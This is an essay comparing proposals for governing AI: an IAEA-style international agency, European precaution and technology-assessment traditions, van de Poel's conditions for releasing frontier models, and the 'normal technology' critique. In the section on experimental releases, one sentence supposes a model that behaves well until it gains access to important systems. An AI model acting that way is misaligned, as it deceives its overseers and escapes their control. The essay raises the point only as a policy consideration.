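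The IDA resembles the IAEA most closely in its inspections, where Kirchschläger follows the IAEA statute almost word for word. As he says, the power to approve products comes from medicines regulators. The IDA could also fine a state a share of its budget, which no UN agency can do today. An "IAEA for AI" with all these powers would be much stronger than the IAEA.

Kirchschläger follows the nuclear statute so closely that he also copies its main gap, which is that it does not require states to accept inspection. The IDA would apply safeguards at the request of a state or company, as the IAEA does under its own statute. The NPT added a duty to accept inspection for nuclear material. For AI, Kirchschläger leaves that duty to binding agreements that states would negotiate under the IDA's auspices. In an emergency the agency could create a binding instrument itself, but he does not explain how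 it would bind a state that objected. He wants a UN resolution to adopt the statute, but General Assembly resolutions do not normally bind states.

A 2024 policy brief by Shamira Ahmed of the Data Economy Policy Hub and Kirchschlaeger gives more attention to the agency's role in promoting the technology. They wrote it for T20 Brasil, the network of think tanks that advised the G20 during Brazil's presidency, and asked the G20 to support an IDA and use it to help countries with little AI industry of their own. The brief treats data as a public good that countries should share on fair terms. It also calls for cooperation among developing countries and for tests of how well language models handle languages with little training data. It uses the IAEA to argue that one institution can both promote and police a technology.

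The brief ends with three scenarios. In the first, no one acts and AI comes to govern people. In the second, a body like the IPCC or ICAO gives people a place to discuss AI, but AI develops outside their control. In the third, the IDA enables people to govern AI. The brief does not include a scenario in which states create the IDA and it fails.

### Yoghurt and medicines

Kirchschläger often compares AI with ordinary products. He told Kromp that everything from yoghurt to medicines must be approved before sale, while AI systems, which he considers far more dangerous, need no such approval. He blames expensive lobbying for this. He also says that politicians face threats of losing visibility in search engines and on social media before the next election, though he gave no example when he said this.

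Medicines support his point, since a company cannot sell one without permission. Yoghurt is a weaker example. In the EU, a dairy needs approval for its premises and must meet hygiene rules, but it can launch a new flavour without permission unless an ingredient is new to the European diet. Food law relies mostly on general standards, inspections and recalls. That might suit everyday AI better than drug-style approval, because no regulator could run trials on every app. The claim that AI escapes approval is also a little too broad, because the EU will require conformity assessments for high-risk uses.

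Kirchschläger's 15th principle requires national authorities to approve every data-based system, as they approve drugs, and his 16th requires them to approve research projects as well. He expects strict rules to help business, as he says they helped American aviation. His evidence for this is a remark by the head of a software company at a workshop in Zurich in 2019.

### Present harms and doomsday warnings

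Kirchschläger names five global threats: growing inequality, damage to the environment, constant violations of privacy, manipulation of voters and consumers, and threats to security, among which he counts harm to children's mental health, cyberattacks and military uses. In November 2026 he described the whole life cycle of AI systems, from the mining of raw materials and production in low-cost countries to breaches of privacy and copyright when people use them. He also objected to monopolies that overcharge, AI-generated sexual images of children, and data centres that use up local groundwater.

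He has a new word for the pattern, "Dominismus". Universität Luzern's *«Wir sind ‹KI› nicht einmal egal!»* reports on the launch of his book *Ethik der «KI»* ("Ethics of 'AI'") on 30 November. At the launch, he said that a few multinational companies had taken technological progress hostage to increase their profits and power, and were coming to dominate how people think, feel and decide. The book also calls for classrooms without AI. When Kromp asked whether it would have been wrong to let AI summarise the book for her, he replied that she would have been complicit in human-rights violations. But he had told Kathpress that society should not hold individual users solely responsible.

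The other proposals for an agency cover very little of this and mostly concentrate on catastrophic risks. Most of the harms Kirchschläger describes already have victims, so a regulator would not have to forecast them. But a threshold based on compute would miss many of them, because a small face-recognition program can violate privacy as badly as a frontier model.

Kirchschläger's attitude to catastrophic risks has changed. In 2024 he used them to argue for the IDA. He quoted Elon Musk's view that AI is "far more dangerous than nukes", and he and Ahmed wrote that its potential dangers appear to exceed those of nuclear weapons. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *KI* notes that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI have since warned of the end of humanity, before it turns to present dangers. Kirchschläger later told Kromp that people should ask very critically what such companies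 want, because spreading doomsday scenarios is in their business interest.

Kirchschläger may be right about the companies' motive, since a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising it, but the warning could still be true. Mary Robinson and Geoffrey Hinton, who have no AI to sell, are also worried. The philosopher Claudia Paganini says in Kathpress' *Theologin* that people should take the warnings about loss of control seriously without dramatising them. Kirchschläger's principles still ban superintelligence, so he presumably distrusts the companies' reasons for talking about the danger more than he doubts the danger.

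### Who has endorsed it

Universität Luzern lists UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the Dalai Lama, Popes Francis and Leo XIV, Bill Gates and Sam Altman as supporters of the IDA and of AI based on human rights, but quotes none of them. Where Kirchschläger's articles quote supporters, the quotations usually support something broader or weaker than his plan.

The Elders came closest to this proposal in May 2023, when they called for "a new international AI safety agency" modeled on the NPT and the IAEA. They wanted AI to be used consistently with human rights treaties, and asked a country or group of countries to start the drafting of a treaty through the UN General Assembly. Kirchschläger says they took both of his proposals from his 2021 book. The passage he quotes is consistent with that, but it doesn't mention him, the IDA, or approval before sale.

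Guterres said in June 2023 that he "would be favorable to the idea" of an AI agency "inspired by" the IAEA. A month later, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, demanded "urgent action". Kirchschläger counts Türk as a supporter of an institution like the IDA. But Türk spoke of a UN role in "convening key stakeholders and advising on progress", which sounds more like the IPCC, a model Kirchschläger rejects. The UN Human Rights Council and the General Assembly adopted resolutions in 2023 and 2024 that apply human rights to digital technology, but neither body used them to create or request an agency.

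Pope Francis asked for a binding treaty on AI in his peace message for 2024, and Kirchschläger advises the Vatican's department for human development. Altman has called for an agency like the IAEA, but the one he described in 2023 would not have covered most of the harms on Kirchschläger's list. The IDA was a "Champion" in a 2024 contest for digital projects, according to *International Data-Based Systems Agency*, on the website of the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. The award does not commit the UN to anything.

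The university says that UN member states are working towards both proposals, but does not name the states. JETZT's *Vergiss deinen Arbeitsplatz, angeblich gefährdet KI die Menschheit* (2026) does report that several states, including Austria, have suggested an international body that could carry out inspections, set binding standards and call an emergency meeting if AI systems passed certain levels of capability. The power to call emergency meetings suggests that these governments are thinking about catastrophes at least as much as about privacy. Kirchschläger now hopes that a state will take up his plan at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

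### Can inspectors check for human rights?

An IAEA inspector compares a measured quantity of uranium with a declared one. Kirchschläger believes violations of rights are just as identifiable, but many rights have limits and can conflict. Software that scans private messages for images of child abuse protects children but intrudes on everyone else's privacy, and European lawmakers have argued for years about whether to allow it. Kirchschläger would resolve such conflicts through indivisibility, the principle that each right must be realised as fully as is compatible with all the others. This describes a good outcome, but an inspector would still need a way to decide how much scanning is too much.

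Legislators can supply that detail. The EU's data protection law turns a right into duties that an official can check, such as having a legal basis for collecting data and deleting it on request. International inspection also has a precedent. Under a protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, a committee of experts can visit any place of detention in a member state and talk to prisoners in private. The committee deals with a single prohibition and one kind of site, and it cannot impose fines. Kirchschläger's enforcement committees could do similar work once states had agreed on equally specific rules. States would probably have to do this one right at a time.

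Some of his principles are specific but too strict for current technology. The ninth requires self-learning systems to be fully predictable. Kirchschläger acknowledged to Kathpress that even researchers often cannot trace how an AI system arrives at its results. If the IDA applied the principle literally, it could not approve any of today's large language models. He accepts no compromise on explainability, because without it nobody could assign responsibility, and he thinks that would shake the foundations of liberal states. He is less consistent on predictability. He asks who would board an aircraft without knowing that it could normally fly, but "normally" is a much lower standard than full predictability, and testing could meet it.

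### A very wide mandate

The IDA would have to judge research, products and their use in every industry. Each system would also have to serve the Sustainable Development Goals, which range from ending poverty to protecting the oceans. An official might have to decide, for example, whether a chess program serves these goals.

To share the work, Kirchschläger proposes that national authorities handle approvals with the IDA's support, and that AI help screen applications before people make the final decision. If AI can recognise tumour cells, he argues, it can also recognise racist or sexist apps. The comparison is weak, because a laboratory can check whether a cell is malignant, while people disagree about what makes an app sexist. The division of labour is also unclear. Under his principles, national authorities handle approvals, but his list of powers lets the IDA decide on market access,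 and he does not settle what happens when the two disagree.

Companies would also be members of the agency that licenses them. Kirchschläger justifies this by citing their economic power and the responsibility that comes with it, and he gives the private sector only an advisory role beside states and civil society. The arrangement is still odd, given that he accuses the same companies of ethics-washing. A narrower agency that began with a few of the bans he proposes, such as the one on social scoring, would be easier to run and harder for companies to influence.

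### Harms that need no scarce material

The IAEA can do its job because a bomb requires plutonium or enriched uranium, and both are hard to make. Using AI to violate privacy or manipulate voters requires no such material. Ahmed and Kirchschlaeger accept that AI is intangible and changes quickly, but say that these same characteristics would allow the IDA to monitor systems and intervene. The similarities they list between AI and nuclear technology include cybersecurity, data management and safety procedures, which matter just as much in banks and hospitals. Kirchschlaeger's objection to ICAO, that aviation is a self-contained industry, also counts against the IAEA, because nuclear power is one too.

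Kirchschläger replies that AI systems need electricity and a connection, so the authorities can cut them off, and that they leave traces in data, so investigators can find out who is responsible. He adds that people have restrained themselves before, with nuclear technology and, through a 1987 treaty, with the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The ozone precedent has the same weakness as the nuclear one, because the treaty covered particular substances that officials could count. Cutting the connection would not stop a model downloaded to a laptop, and the person running it could delete the traces.

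His reply works much better for large online services. It is publicly known who runs Meta's platforms and ChatGPT, and regulators can learn that a company collects personal data without searching for a hidden plant. For most of the harms he lists, the hard part is getting access to a company's records and making it comply. Data protection and competition authorities already do this within their own borders, and they may be a better model for the IDA than the IAEA is.

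## Precaution, technology assessment and responsible innovation in European institutes

Kirchschläger argues for an agency on the basis of human rights. Other European philosophers start from the problem that governments have to decide what to do about a new technology before anyone knows its effects. Some would refuse to take the risk, while others would introduce the technology gradually and observe its effects.

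### Hans Jonas and the bad prognosis

In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, the philosopher Hans Jonas argued that traditional ethics dealt with acts whose effects were close at hand, such as breaking a promise or hurting a neighbour. Modern technology can alter the whole planet and even human heredity, and many of the people it affects do not exist yet. Jonas therefore said people should act only in ways "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life".

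*The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution* (Bertrand, 2019) traces this duty to Jonas's philosophy of nature. Jonas thought that living things strive to stay alive and that this striving is good in itself. In his view, humans must take responsibility for protecting it because only they can. Bertrand finds the argument weak because it depends on a rational metaphysics that Jonas never quite established. The gap may not matter much in practice, since most people agree that humanity should not die out.

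Jonas also had a rule for choosing between forecasts, which he called a "heuristics of fear". Technology has become too powerful for anyone to predict all its effects, so experts will disagree, and Jonas wanted people to listen to those who warn of catastrophe. *A comparative study on the governance approaches for biotechnological risks* takes the rule to mean that pessimistic predictions count for more than optimistic ones but don't override every other consideration.

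Jonas defended the rule by arguing that people may bet their own money, but nobody may bet the existence of humanity, because it isn't theirs to lose. He made an exception for gambles to avert total ruin, but not for gambles to improve a tolerable world. On this view, an AI company cannot justify even a small chance of human extinction by promising to cure cancer. It would have to claim that its work prevents something worse. Some developers do claim this, saying that having a careful company at the frontier is safer than leaving the frontier to careless ones.

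The rule gives a lot of power to whoever makes the most frightening forecast. In the 1980s the engineer Eric Drexler described "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny robots copy themselves until they have consumed everything on Earth. He later said it was unlikely. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, uses it to show how a thrilling but improbable story can draw attention away from more important problems. Jonas's reply to people who laugh at failed warnings was that "The prophecy of doom is made to avert its coming" (quoted in *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Claremont Review of Books). That is a fair defence, but it also makes warnings hard to check, because a disaster that people prevented looks the same afterwards as one that was never going to happen.

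For AI, Jonas's rule favours a moratorium until developers can rule out the worst forecasts, which is close to what supporters of a ban on superintelligence want. Jonas said much less about who should enforce such restraint. He doubted that democracies would accept the sacrifices, and critics accused him of sympathy for benevolent tyranny.

### The precautionary principle

Lawmakers have adopted a milder rule. At the 1992 Rio summit, states agreed that "lack of full scientific certainty" does not justify postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The EU treaties make precaution a basis of environmental policy, and European judges have extended it to health. In 1998 the European Court of Justice upheld a ban on exports of British beef. The European Commission had imposed the ban in 1996, when scientists thought it likely that mad cow disease could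 infect people but had not proved it.

According to *The Idea of Precaution*, which deals with biotechnology, a duty to take precautions arises when serious damage is possible and nobody can reliably estimate its probability. This uncertainty separates precaution from ordinary risk management, such as when engineers estimate a reactor's risk by multiplying known failure rates. Philosophers who judge acts by their consequences and those who believe in strict duties largely agree on what precaution requires, including gathering the missing information.

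The burden of proof can fall on people who fear harm, who must show that their fear is plausible, or on the developer, who must show that the fear is unfounded. For a frontier model, the first option would require critics to describe a plausible way the model could cause harm, perhaps by demonstrating that a similar model can break into computer systems. The second option leads to a system similar to drug licensing.

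The standard objection to the precautionary principle, which the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has pressed hardest, is that it forbids everything. If a government allows AI to diagnose patients, some may die from its mistakes, but if the government refuses, others may die because no doctor saw them in time. Both harms are serious and uncertain, so a government that applies the principle consistently can neither allow the technology nor refuse it. Sunstein thinks people reach a decision under the principle only by noticing one danger and overlooking the other.

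One reply gives extra weight to harm that people cause. *Germline gene editing and the precautionary principle* attributes it to Weckert and Moor, who point out that most people consider it worse to drown a child than to fail to save one who is drowning. Suppose a regulator expects a medical AI to save 300 lives a year and to cause 200 deaths through bad advice. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours approval. If each death the AI causes counts double, the 200 deaths count as 400, more than the 300 lives saved, and the regulator should refuse. The reply works only if harming is morally different from failing to help. It is also awkward for governments, because withholding a working treatment from a patient looks a lot like harming them.

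A different reply limits the precautionary principle to catastrophes. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that people should guard against the worst outcome when they cannot estimate the odds, when the outcome would be unacceptable, and when they care relatively little about the gains they would give up. Sunstein himself accepts a version for catastrophic risks. With AI, the disagreement is mostly about how much people care about the gains. For example, a ten-year wait for better medicines may be acceptable to a healthy person but not to someone with a fatal illness.

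Daniel Steel, another philosopher, requires that any precaution be judged by the same standard as the danger it addresses. If a ban could itself plausibly cause a catastrophe, the regulator has to look for another measure. This seems the best of the three replies, because regulators rarely have to choose between a total ban and no restrictions. They could, for example, allow the medical AI only where a doctor checks its advice.

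The precautionary principle has already produced strong controls. Under REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year generally has to register it and supply safety data before selling it. A similar rule for frontier AI models would keep them off the market until their developers had submitted test results. But the principle only gives a reason to act, so legislators would still have to decide which tests count and how much danger is acceptable, and a regulator would need the means to check the results.

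### Collingridge's dilemma

Precaution depends on someone seeing the danger early. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in Britain, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why this is difficult. While a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they do not know how it will affect society. By the time they know, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

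The refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer were introduced around 1930 as a safe replacement for poisonous gases, and for decades they seemed harmless. By the time scientists worked out the danger in 1974, the chemicals were in refrigerators and spray cans all over the world, and governments took another 13 years to agree on a treaty. It helped that manufacturers could develop substitutes.

Collingridge recommended taking small steps, learning from mistakes, and choosing technologies that people can still alter or abandon later. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. A developer that keeps a model's weights private fits his advice better than one that publishes them, because it can still correct or withdraw the model after learning from public use.

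Most European institutions have tried to learn more about a technology's effects early in its development. Van de Poel counts constructive technology assessment, value sensitive design and responsible innovation among these attempts. He thinks they are worthwhile but cannot rule out surprises.

### Technology assessment for parliaments

Members of parliament vote on technologies that few of them understand, and the companies that understand these technologies best have a commercial interest in the outcome. The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to give its members independent advice, and several European parliaments followed in the 1980s.

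The German parliament's technology assessment office opened in 1990. The Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe runs it. A parliamentary committee chooses the topics. The office then commissions reports from outside experts, compares them, and writes a study of the technology's likely effects and what parliament could do about them. It usually sets out several options and leaves the choice to the politicians. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the office published a background paper on how language models work, where they fail and what they might mean for education.

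The Rathenau Institute in The Hague, which the Dutch government founded in 1986, advises parliament too, but puts more effort into public debate. It is named after Gerhart Rathenau, a physicist who had led a Dutch inquiry into the social effects of microelectronics. In 2017 it proposed two new human rights to the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe: a right not to be measured, analysed or coached by machines, and a right to meaningful human contact, for example in the care of old people. The assembly included versions of both in a recommendation that year, but its recommendations do not bind governments.

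Technology assessment suits a general-purpose technology like AI better than most arms control tools do, because assessors can study effects on schools, jobs or care homes that chip inspections would miss. The natural institution for this work is a permanent, publicly funded office in every parliament, perhaps with a right to see developers' test results. Without that right, assessors depend largely on published research and what companies agree to tell them. They also cannot make companies act on their reports, so technology assessment can inform a control regime but cannot replace one.

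### Responsible innovation and design for values

Advocates of responsible innovation want to raise difficult questions in the laboratory, before there is a product to regulate. In 2013, Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten set out four tasks for researchers: anticipate possible effects, examine their own assumptions, include other people in the discussion, and change course in response.

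They had tried the method on a project studying whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. The British team wanted to test a delivery system by spraying water from a balloon a kilometre above the ground. The water was harmless, but a research council made the test conditional on an independent panel's approval, and the panel also looked at where the work might lead. The panel asked for more consultation with the public and critics, and the council postponed the test in 2011. The team cancelled it the following year, partly because of a dispute about a patent application.

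The panel could delay the test because the research council was paying for it. Private companies pay for most frontier AI, so a research council has little power over them. A government that wanted such panels for large training runs would have to make them compulsory, which would amount to licensing. It could more easily apply the method to public supercomputers, by attaching the same conditions to the use of its chips.

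Philosophers and engineers at Delft University of Technology work on a related approach, design for values. Jeroen van den Hoven, one of its leading advocates, often cites the Dutch smart electricity meter. The meters could report consumption every 15 minutes, which would reveal when people were at home, and in 2009 the Dutch Senate refused to make them compulsory. Van den Hoven argues that the project could have avoided a lot of trouble if its engineers had treated privacy as a requirement from the start.

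Designers who use this method translate a value into a norm and then into a requirement that an engineer can test. For a chatbot that teenagers use, the value might be mental health, and the norm might be that the chatbot should not make users dependent on it. One requirement could be that it never discourages a user from seeing friends, which testers could check in thousands of simulated conversations. Such requirements could go into technical standards and then into the EU's conformity assessments. However, a general-purpose model has so many uses that no list of requirements will cover them all. The designers, who usually work for the company developing the system, also decide which values to include.

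A wider Dutch programme, Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, brings Delft together with Twente, Utrecht, Eindhoven and other universities for ten years from 2020. Its researchers study how technologies change the concepts people use to judge them. They often cite the mechanical ventilator, which could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had stopped working. Doctors and lawmakers then had to decide what counted as death, and many countries adopted the concept of brain death. AI raises similar questions about authorship and responsibility. The programme can help lawmakers notice when an old term no longer fits, but it doesn't propose a regulator.

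### A model release as a social experiment

Ibo van de Poel, also at Delft, takes up Collingridge's preference for small steps. He calls a technology experimental when people have too little experience with it to judge its risks and benefits. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display, was experimental when it came out, while a bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is a mixed case, since engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years but have hardly begun to store waste that must remain safe for up to 10,000 years. Introducing an experimental technology amounts to an experiment on society.

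Medical researchers need the informed consent of the people they experiment on. Van de Poel thinks this rule fails for technology. Nobody could find and ask everyone a new technology might affect, and even if someone could, a single refusal would stop it, however much others would gain. People also can't give informed consent to risks that nobody has discovered. He therefore went back to the principles behind the rule: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy and treat them justly. He compared these with three codes for research on human beings (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule) and adapted the codes' requirements into 16 conditions for new technologies.

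The table applies them to a company that releases a frontier model to the public over the internet and keeps the weights to itself.

| Van de Poel's condition | What it would mean for the release |
|---|---|
| 1. No other reasonable way to learn about the risks and benefits | The company first finishes its laboratory tests and trials with vetted users |
| 2. Monitoring that respects privacy | The company looks for misuse without building files on its users |
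| 3. Ability and willingness to adapt or stop | The company can switch the model off, and agrees in advance when it will |
| 4. Containment of risks as far as reasonable | Misuse filters, limits on what the model can do by itself, and protection against theft |
| 5. Deliberate scaling up | Access widens in steps, with time to study the results of each |
| 6. Flexibility and no lock-in | Customers can change to another model or go back to their old methods |
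| 7. No damage to society's resilience | Hospitals and power companies keep staff who can work without the model |
| 8. Reasonable expectation of social benefit | The company can point to likely gains, for example in research or programming |
| 9. Clear division of responsibilities | The developer, its business customers and the regulator know who monitors and who can stop the release |
| 10. Information for the people in the experiment | Users know about the risks, and so do job applicants whose letters the model reads |
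| 11. Approval by democratically legitimate bodies | A parliament, or an agency that answers to it, agrees to the release |
| 12. Influence over how the experiment runs | Users and other affected people can get the company to change its plans |
| 13. Ability to withdraw | People can avoid the model without serious loss |
| 14. Protection for vulnerable people | Special safeguards for children and people in mental distress, or no access |
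| 15. Fair distribution of hazards and benefits | The people who bear the risks also share in the gains |
| 16. Reversible harm, or compensation | The company can repair the damage or pay for it |

A careful company could meet many of these conditions by itself. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 showed that a developer can stop a release when the model runs on computers the developer controls. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could not have met the third condition. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 was a form of scaling up, but 12 days with a small group of partners cannot show how a model will affect schools or the job market.

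Conditions 11 to 13 are much harder for a company to satisfy. It cannot supply democratic approval, and no law now in force in the EU or the American states requires a frontier model to have it. Users can close their accounts, but a translator whose clients have switched to AI cannot leave the experiment. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* applies van de Poel's framework to AI at work, where withdrawing is particularly difficult because employees who refuse to use a system may lose their jobs.

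The comparison with an experiment also has limits. According to *Editors' Overview*, Kroes argues that "control" loses its standard meaning when researchers move from scientific experiments to technology in society. If exam results fall in the year after a release, nobody can rerun the year without the model to find out whether the model caused the drop. Condition 2 may therefore produce a lot of data that supports few firm conclusions.

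A more serious problem is that people can learn by trial and error only if they survive the errors. Van de Poel's approach works well for biased hiring software, which a company can correct after the first complaints, but badly for a model that might help someone make a pandemic virus, or that behaves well until it has access to important systems. Jonas would refuse such an experiment outright. Van de Poel asks for containment and prior testing, but he also distrusts planning that focuses on extreme scenarios. The two philosophers would probably disagree about how much weight to give warnings about superintelligence.

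Van de Poel treats his 16 conditions as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override, not as a checklist, and he expects people to revise them with experience. A government could apply them through committees modelled on those that review the ethics of medical trials, with power to approve each stage of a release and to halt it. Van de Poel doesn't propose such a body, and he leaves the organisation of the public debate to another article. The framework therefore doesn't specify who would inspect companies, what penalties they would face, or how to treat a company that meets 12 of the 16 conditions.

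### How the Munich and Oxford institutes work

The Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (IEAI) at the Technical University of Munich was founded in 2019. It pairs engineers with social scientists, lawyers and philosophers, and aims to produce ethical guidelines that developers anywhere can use. It once divided more than €1.3 million among seven three-year projects on subjects such as AI in schools, courts, mining and city traffic. Its *Project PIs* page lists a project on accountability in AI-driven legal systems and visiting researchers for 2026, including a philosopher from Kyoto and the head of an AI company.

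Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI opened in 2021 and belongs to the university's philosophy faculty. *About the Institute* lists its themes as human rights, governance, health and care, the family, and the differences between human and artificial intelligence. Its researchers produce academic papers, white papers, apps and open-source code. In March 2025 the institute brought 150 people to Oxford to discuss generative AI in social care, including care workers' organisations, people with experience of care and the responsible minister. Participants then helped write a white paper led by Caroline Green, the institute's director of research. The institute reports that its fellowship programme held a workshop at Westminster in May on copyright and tracing the origin of creative work.

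In both programmes, unlike in arms control, researchers work out rules for one area of use at a time with the people involved. This makes the rules more practical, but the researchers leave frontier models themselves mostly to others. The institutes can publish guidance, but a care company can legally ignore it.

Oxford's institute hopes to do for AI what philosophers did for medical ethics forty years ago, when ethical advice led to a control regime. In 1982 the British government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on test-tube fertilisation and embryo research. Her committee recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days. Parliament wrote both into law in 1990, and the authority has licensed clinics and research since 1991. The committee succeeded partly because a government had asked for its advice, and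 because its limit was simple to state and check, whereas philosophers have not yet found an equally simple limit for AI.

### The dispute over money

Facebook funded the start of the ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Quiñonero Candela (2019) promised $7.5 million over five years on the company's behalf in *Facebook and the Technical University of Munich Announce New Independent TUM Institute*, and TUM (2019) gave the sum as €6.5 million. The German site Netzpolitik described the grant in *Warum Facebook ein Institut für Ethik in München finanziert* as successful marketing for a company that wanted to regain trust.

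Christoph Lütge, the institute's founding director, defended the arrangement in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions* (2019). He said the agreement left researchers "entirely free" to choose their subjects, and that no Facebook employee would sit on the advisory board. He also said the money would pay for temporary researchers rather than permanent professors, so the institute would have less reason to please Facebook to win a second grant. He saw nothing wrong with a company improving its reputation if the research also made algorithms fairer and safer. Virginia Dignum, then at Delft, warned universities about ethics-washing in general but said she did not know enough about the Munich institute to judge it.

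In July 2019 Verena Osgyan, a Green member of the Bavarian parliament, asked the state government whether it knew what was in Facebook's contract with the university. In its answer, printed in Bayerischer Landtag's *Anfragen zum Plenum zur Plenarsitzung am 16./17./18. Juli 2019* (2019), the science ministry said that it did not have the exact text but ruled out any influence by Facebook, citing the university's assurances. Christian Kreiss, a professor at Aalen, later wrote about the contract in *Der Tagesspiegel*. It required the university to get Facebook's written approval to appoint a different director. Although this clause did not let Facebook edit papers, it gave the company a say in who set the institute's direction, so the ministry's assurance was too strong.

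The IEAI has since found other backers. Its past and current supporters and partners include Meta (Facebook's parent company), IBM, Fujitsu, the insurer Munich Re, the testing company TÜV SÜD, the German research ministry and the EU's research programme, according to its own list. This wider group makes it less dependent on any one company, but some of the newer backers have their own interests. TÜV SÜD and Munich Re would gain business if testing or insurance for AI became compulsory.

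Oxford's money came from one man, Stephen Schwarzman, a co-founder of the investment company Blackstone. The Independent's *Trump-supporting billionaire gives Oxford University £150m to help stop AI destroying humanity* reports that the vice-chancellor dismissed the controversy over Schwarzman's support for President Trump. His gifts have since reached £185 million, but they paid for a humanities centre, and the institute is only a small part of it. Schwarzman's business interests may matter more than his politics, because Blackstone has since become one of the world's largest investors in data centres. No evidence has emerged that he has influenced the institute's research.

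Such funding is common. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) found that 77 of the 149 computer science professors whose funding it could trace had received money directly from large technology companies. It estimated that 58 percent of AI ethics faculty look to those companies for money. These figures do not prove that anyone changed a conclusion. Funding is more likely to affect which questions researchers choose. A scholar who hopes for a grant from an AI company may choose to study fairer algorithms rather than ask whether the company should have a licence.

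Public money would avoid that problem but would leave the institutes dependent on politicians. The US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and the office closed. In 2011 the Danish government ended state funding for the Danish Board of Technology, which was known internationally for asking panels of ordinary citizens to question experts and write their own recommendations.

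## The case against treating AI as a dangerous technology

Supporters of inspection, licensing, bans and ethical review disagree about the remedy, but they all think AI needs special treatment. Critics doubt this for unrelated reasons. Some think existing laws and regulators can deal with AI wherever people use it. Others think no global body could oversee something so complex, or that restrictions would do more harm than AI would.

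### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral student there, made the fullest case for ordinary regulation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the economy over decades while people stayed in charge of them. A few months later, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they explained that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

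They expect slow change because a better model has little effect until somebody builds a product with it and people reorganise their work around the product. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and retrained their workers. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, productivity statistics hardly showed the benefit. Generative AI seemed to be following the same pattern in August 2024, when 40 percent of American adults used it but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

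People adopt AI most slowly where mistakes are serious. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which usually means that the doctor already suspects an infection. Hospitals have good reason to be cautious after failures like this, and the FDA's supervision of medical devices slows adoption further.

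If the harm comes from how people use AI, the regulators who know each use are the natural ones to deal with it. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American regulators introduced new limits that pause trading when prices move too fast. They did not need to license the algorithms. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticise rules that treat a whole field, such as hiring, as high-risk, because software that reads scanned application forms is much less dangerous than software that rejects applicants. (The EU's AI Act goes some way to meet this objection by exempting narrow procedural tasks.)

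Some critics of treating AI as a dangerous technology don't think developers can build a model that nobody can misuse. If someone asks a model for a persuasive email, the model cannot tell whether the sender works in marketing or is trying to steal passwords. A model that refused every such request would be useless to honest people. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training give better protection, and they also work against fraud committed without AI.

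### Resilience or non-proliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as export controls, licences to build models and bans on publishing weights. They think such policies rely on a single barrier. If someone steals a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails and everyone who relied on it is unprepared. Limiting the number of developers also means thousands of products will run on the same few models and share their flaws, much as the many machines running Windows in the 2000s shared the flaws that let computer worms spread.

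They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience against cyberattacks means helping schools, hospitals and power companies test their own systems, and paying people who report flaws. For biological weapons, it means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

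The journalist Derek Thompson accepts much of Kapoor and Narayanan's economic argument but not their view of the risks. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he argued that AI's dangerous abilities can surprise even its developers, and that this justifies "extraordinary" regulation. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call a measure extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms that have not yet happened, burdens people who would not cause the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic in June 2026 did all three. A licensing law passed by Congress would still do the first two, so they would want strong reasons for it.

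They also ask where supporters of restriction would stop. A government that began by delaying a few releases might go on to ban open models and then limit where AI researchers may work. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

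This argument rests on the principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Many reasonable people reject the belief that AI could kill everyone. But a strict version of the principle would forbid most precautions, including the 1996 European ban on British beef.

### How the argument has fared in 2026

The economic forecast has held up fairly well. Thompson agreed in May that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked easy to automate. Averages can hide losses among particular groups, such as people looking for a first job. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk to historians in November, called the adoption of generative AI so normal that it is boring.

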